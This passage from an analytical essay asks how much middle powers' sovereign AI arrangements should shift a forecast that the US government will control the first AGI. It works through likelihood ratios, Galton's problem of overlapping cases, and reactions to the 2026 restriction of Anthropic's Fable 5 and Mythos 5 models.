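The reader's argument is stronger. IBM's history shows how much the stage matters, since government money dominated computing in the 1950s but the commercial industry could support itself by the early 1960s. A single score of one-third for the computer cannot reflect that change. For AGI, the relevant stage is probably the training and release of a very expensive system by an established company, which is much closer to a wartime aircraft factory than to the Wright brothers' workshop. However, better coding would not necessarily raise the rate, because some technologies that began in government laboratories later became mostly private.

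*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a later paper by Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney, shows how sensitive the result is. They applied their strict test for a government-led project and left out the Human Genome Project, nanotechnology and the virus research because those were not purely American. Government-led projects made up 40% of general-purpose technologies, 57% of technologies with civilian and military uses, and 63% of ambitious scientific projects. A simple statistical model that treats all five of their reference classes as equally informative gives a 59% chance of a government-led AI project (90% interval 21% to 88%), about twice the forum study's 28%.

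The two datasets also differ on how the government works when it takes charge. In the forum study, contractors completed only 22% of the government-controlled innovations, while in the later dataset, consortia and private contracts are the most common arrangements. Some of the difference comes from how the Manhattan Project is classified. The forum study treats the project's staff as government employees, while Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite the project as an example of a consortium.

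Anderson-Samways and Delaney's data support the military explanation. A simple average across the reference classes suggests that a government-led project would have a 77% chance of coming under the military or an intelligence agency. The workshop participants, who met before that figure had been calculated, gave an average estimate of 46% for an AI project.

Neither dataset can show whether followers' arrangements predict the leader's, because neither covers what other countries did with the same technologies. Testing this would require scoring Britain, France, Japan and others on each innovation, noting which country moved first, and checking how often the most common arrangement among followers matched the American one.

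## How far should these cases change a forecast?

*Will the US Government Control the First AGI?*, a forum study of past innovations, found government control in about 28% of them, which a forecaster could use as a starting probability that the US government will control the first AGI. The study raises the figure only slightly, to 30 or 31%, after allowing for AGI's likely cost and for geopolitical tension. The arrangements in Riyadh, Paris and Ottawa should change the forecast only if they would probably look different depending on what Washington is going to do.

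### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Here the evidence is the set of middle-power arrangements, and the hypotheses are that the US government will control the first AGI and that it will not.

To use the ratio, a forecaster converts the starting probability into odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back into a probability. A 28% chance means odds of 28 to 72, or about 0.39. If the arrangements are 1.5 times as likely if Washington takes control as if it doesn't, the odds rise to about 0.58, or a probability of about 37%. Nobody has measured the true ratio, so all the ratios here are illustrative.

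| Illustrative assumption about the middle-power arrangements | Ratio | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| They would look the same whatever Washington will do | 1 | 28% |
| They are somewhat more likely if Washington will take control | 1.5 | 37% |
| They are much more likely if Washington will take control | 3 | 54% |
| They are somewhat less likely if Washington will take control | 0.67 | 21% |

When Saudi officials founded HUMAIN, they did not know what Washington would eventually do. The two governments' decisions might still have a common cause, such as a general tendency of governments to take charge of powerful AI, but such an indirect link makes the evidence weaker.

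Suppose there is a 60% chance that this tendency is strong if Washington will take control, and a 40% chance if it will not. Suppose also that the nine countries' arrangements had a 50% chance of arising if the tendency is strong, and a 30% chance if it is weak. The arrangements then have a 42% chance of arising if Washington will take control and a 38% chance if it will not. The ratio of these two chances is only 1.1, which raises the forecast from 28% to 30%. Even if the nine cases proved that the tendency is strong, the ratio would be 60 to 40, or 1.5.

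This calculation can account for the objection that middle powers lack frontier labs. If that lack explains the arrangements, they would have arisen about as often whether the general tendency was strong or weak. The probabilities set at 50% and 30% should then be nearly equal, and their ratio close to 1.

The starting probability can matter more than the likelihood ratio. The forecasting workshop's average estimate was 34%, and a simple model based on five sets of past cases gave 59%, though both used a stricter definition of control. Moving a forecast from 28% to 59% would require a likelihood ratio of 3.7, which is more than the evidence from the nine countries could plausibly support.

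### Eight cases or two?

Suppose that eight of the nine cases each slightly favour government control, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If the cases are independent, the eight ratios multiply to 4.3 and the forecast rises to about 63%. If the eight amount to only two independent cases, the combined ratio is 1.44 and the forecast is about 36%. In that case, more than three-quarters of the rise to 63% came from counting the same evidence repeatedly.

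Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented statistics on marriage customs in several hundred societies, and Francis Galton asked how many of those societies had got their customs from the same source.

Many sovereign AI projects have a common source in Nvidia. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, found 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported the building of "AI factories" by June 2026. These are predesigned data centres that Nvidia sells as a complete package, some of them ready within 90 days. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang told a Paris audience in November 2023 that every country needed to build its own sovereign AI, and he made similar remarks in Dubai. Sovereign AI reportedly brings in about $30 billion, or 14% of the company's revenue. If several governments bought the same product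 after hearing the same sales pitch, their purchases are partly evidence of how well Nvidia sells.

The models overlap too. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM builds on Meta's Llama, and the UAE's K2-Think builds on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. American companies supplied nearly two-thirds of the base models that sovereign projects had disclosed by January 2026, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Meta has since said that its newer Muse Spark model is not suitable for open release in its current form, and Alibaba has also signalled a more closed approach. If both companies stopped publishing weights, many governments might start training models from scratch at about the same time. A forecaster could easily mistake these reactions to the same cause for separate decisions to take control of AI.

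On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a joint research lab with the European Commission that combines public computing power with private investment (Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026)). The lab will start with more than €1 billion and should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. A forecaster should count the lab as one case, even though seven governments joined it.

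Imitation is harder to establish than cooperation. Canada announced its stake in Cohere fourteen months after the United States bought a stake in Intel, and Germany's plan to take a stake in Cohere became public a month later. The German and Canadian plans are clearly related because they concern the same company. But the order of events does not show that Canada copied the United States, since Canada also had its own reasons for supporting Cohere.

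Even the direction of the evidence is uncertain. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Russia have major developers under state ownership or majority control, and the other six countries do not. A forecaster who gave each of the three a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and each of the other six the inverse, would lower the forecast to about 18%. Someone who counted every subsidy, small stake or takeover law as a form of state control could reach 63% from almost the same facts.

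### Foreign reactions to the Fable 5 order

The US government's own actions also connect the cases. When it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, users abroad lost both models at once. Rieger (2026) reports in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* that the Canadian government had gained access to Mythos only that month. Critics said Washington had used a "kill switch" on foreign customers.

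The order led politicians in several countries to demand more domestic AI. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes former British security minister Tom Tugendhat criticising Britain for putting AI safety ahead of building competitive AI. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Singapore and the UK. In its statement *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026), Renew Europe, the Parliament's liberal group, called for faster investment in research and computing. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that politicians who agree on little else wanted AI sovereignty, including the French centrist Gabriel Attal and the Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders.

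India, which is not one of the nine countries, took the clearest policy step. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the government began working on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure to limit the damage from future restrictions. In *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, Stan (2026) describes proposals for a fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year. Each year's funding would be more than four times the total value of India's existing national AI programme.

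In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, proposed reserving some publicly funded computing capacity for frontier research and giving European suppliers preference in public contracts. These recommendations show what the council wanted after the order, but not whether the government was willing to pay for it.

Britain and the EU also lobbied for exemptions to get the American models back, although reports at the time suggested that Washington would refuse Britain (Chandler, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies*). On 17 June the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told G7 leaders that Europe and the United States needed to be "strong partners" in AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*). A government can want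 a domestic alternative and still prefer to keep buying the best foreign model.

The order strengthened a movement that had already begun. The European Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package aims for about €422 billion of investment over a decade, though the Commission had not settled how to finance it. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Wired report that dozens of European governments, companies and other organisations were already leaving large American technology companies or planning to. Nolan reported on 16 June, four days after the order, that Mistral was also already in talks to raise $3.5 billion, the amount it raised in its September funding round.

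Cameron Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) that the order against Anthropic added to existing ambitions for sovereignty. He sees a precedent in Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance. Those leaks led foreign customers to look for alternatives to American technology, and Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, called for a European internet. European distrust of American companies lasted for years.

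In these reactions, the leading power's conduct shaped what its followers did, whereas the prediction runs from the followers to the leading power. Suppose a forecaster had already raised the forecast from 28% to 37% because of the June order. Raising it again by the same ratio, because governments abroad had started sovereign AI projects in response, would give about 47%. The second increase would be a mistake. Those governments would have responded to the order whether or not Washington later took lasting control of its labs, so their reactions have a ratio of 1 and the forecast should stay at 37%.

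They were also mostly about a different fear. American officials restricted the models because of what foreign users might do with them. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance based partly on a workshop held five days after the order, says the main concern abroad was that Washington could switch the models off. It also says that debates about AI sovereignty in many middle powers and emerging economies have rarely focused on large-scale risks such as cyberattacks or rogue AI agents. Sovereign AI projects that respond to dependence are therefore weak evidence of how a government would act if it feared its own lab's model.

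The projects could still affect what Washington does next. Kerry thinks the order damaged the Trump administration's plan to export American AI. If officials come to agree, they may hesitate to cut off foreign users again, and the ratio for that kind of control would fall below 1. After the Snowden leaks, the Obama administration declassified documents and added safeguards for foreigners, partly because American companies were losing business. The Stanford memo warns that a country may be able to use its leverage over AI supplies such as critical minerals and cheap energy only once before others find alternatives. The same could be true of access to American models.

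A combined ratio much above 1.2 is hard to justify after allowing for the indirect link, the reactions to Washington, and the overlap between cases. A ratio of 1.2 would raise the forecast from 28% to about 32%, an increase only slightly larger than the forum study's adjustment for cost and geopolitical tension.

### Lessons and their conditions

Even if nine cases barely change the overall forecast, a forecaster might still learn something from them about how particular arrangements work. Whether a finding from one setting holds in another is a question of external validity, a term the psychologist Donald Campbell introduced in the 1950s.

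*Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), by Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, describes a programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that taught mothers about nutrition and seemed to improve their children's health. A similar programme in Bangladesh achieved little. In many Bangladeshi families, men did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided who ate what, so teaching mothers changed less. Cartwright and Hardie conclude that policymakers need to know which supporting conditions made a policy work, and then check for those conditions in the new place. Forecasters can take the same approach when applying lessons from middle-power AI policy to leading AI powers.

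**Owning an AI company does not by itself provide the money, researchers and chips it needs.** Saudi Arabia has a state-owned AI company, but the country's ALLaM model builds on Meta's work. The Stanford memo finds that many sovereign AI efforts lack clear funding and technical expertise. State ownership does not explain why these efforts lag, because Mistral is private and has also struggled to keep up. Anthropic has raised roughly $125 billion, according to Oman Observer, about eighteen times as much as Mistral.

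This lesson applies in a leading power only if a lab's future progress depends on people or suppliers that the government would not acquire along with the company. That is probably true of researchers at American labs, who could resign. The French AI and Digital Council notes that many developers at large American technology companies are foreign nationals, and it sees US restrictions as an opportunity for Europe to recruit them. But a government that took over a frontier lab would immediately have its trained models, so the lesson is much more relevant to a lab that still needs several breakthroughs than to one that has already built AGI.

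**State backing can give a company influence over its regulator.** In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for foundation models instead of binding rules. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had lobbied for lighter regulation, and Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister who held shares in the company. The companies' government allies helped them influence the law, but the final Act kept binding rules for general-purpose models, though it exempted many open-source ones from some of the requirements.

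Public shareholdings probably mattered less than ministers' hopes for a European rival to OpenAI, since Bpifrance owned only a small part of Mistral. The same could happen in a leading power if officials who want a company to succeed also help set the rules it must follow, and have no good substitute for it. The Trump administration meets the first condition, because it promotes American AI and also enforces export controls. Neither Washington nor Beijing meets the second, because each has several strong labs to choose from.

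American labs might have more influence as a group, especially if officials fear that strict rules would help China. A public stake can also make a government more lenient, so a forecaster who treats every stake as a step towards control could wrongly predict stricter oversight.

**Dependence on foreign suppliers limits control.** The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that EU officials had to negotiate with the White House over access to Anthropic's models after the June order. The EU's cybersecurity agency was among those without access. The wait lasted three months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

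Local data centres do not remove this problem. The French council warns that keeping data and computing power in France would not prevent Washington from cutting off American services. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have promised to challenge any order to suspend their European services in court. Meinhardt and colleagues interpret such promises as an admission that the companies' "sovereign" cloud services are still exposed to American law. Hardware can be a problem too, as when US export controls on Nvidia chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

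This lesson applies to a leading power if its labs need something from abroad that they cannot quickly replace, and if a foreign government is willing to withhold it. China meets both conditions. Beijing could take over DeepSeek and still be short of Nvidia's best chips. The United States relies on Taiwan to make its most advanced chips, but Taiwan has little reason to withhold them because it depends on American military support. A war over Taiwan could still interrupt the supply, and owning the labs would not help Washington replace the lost chips.
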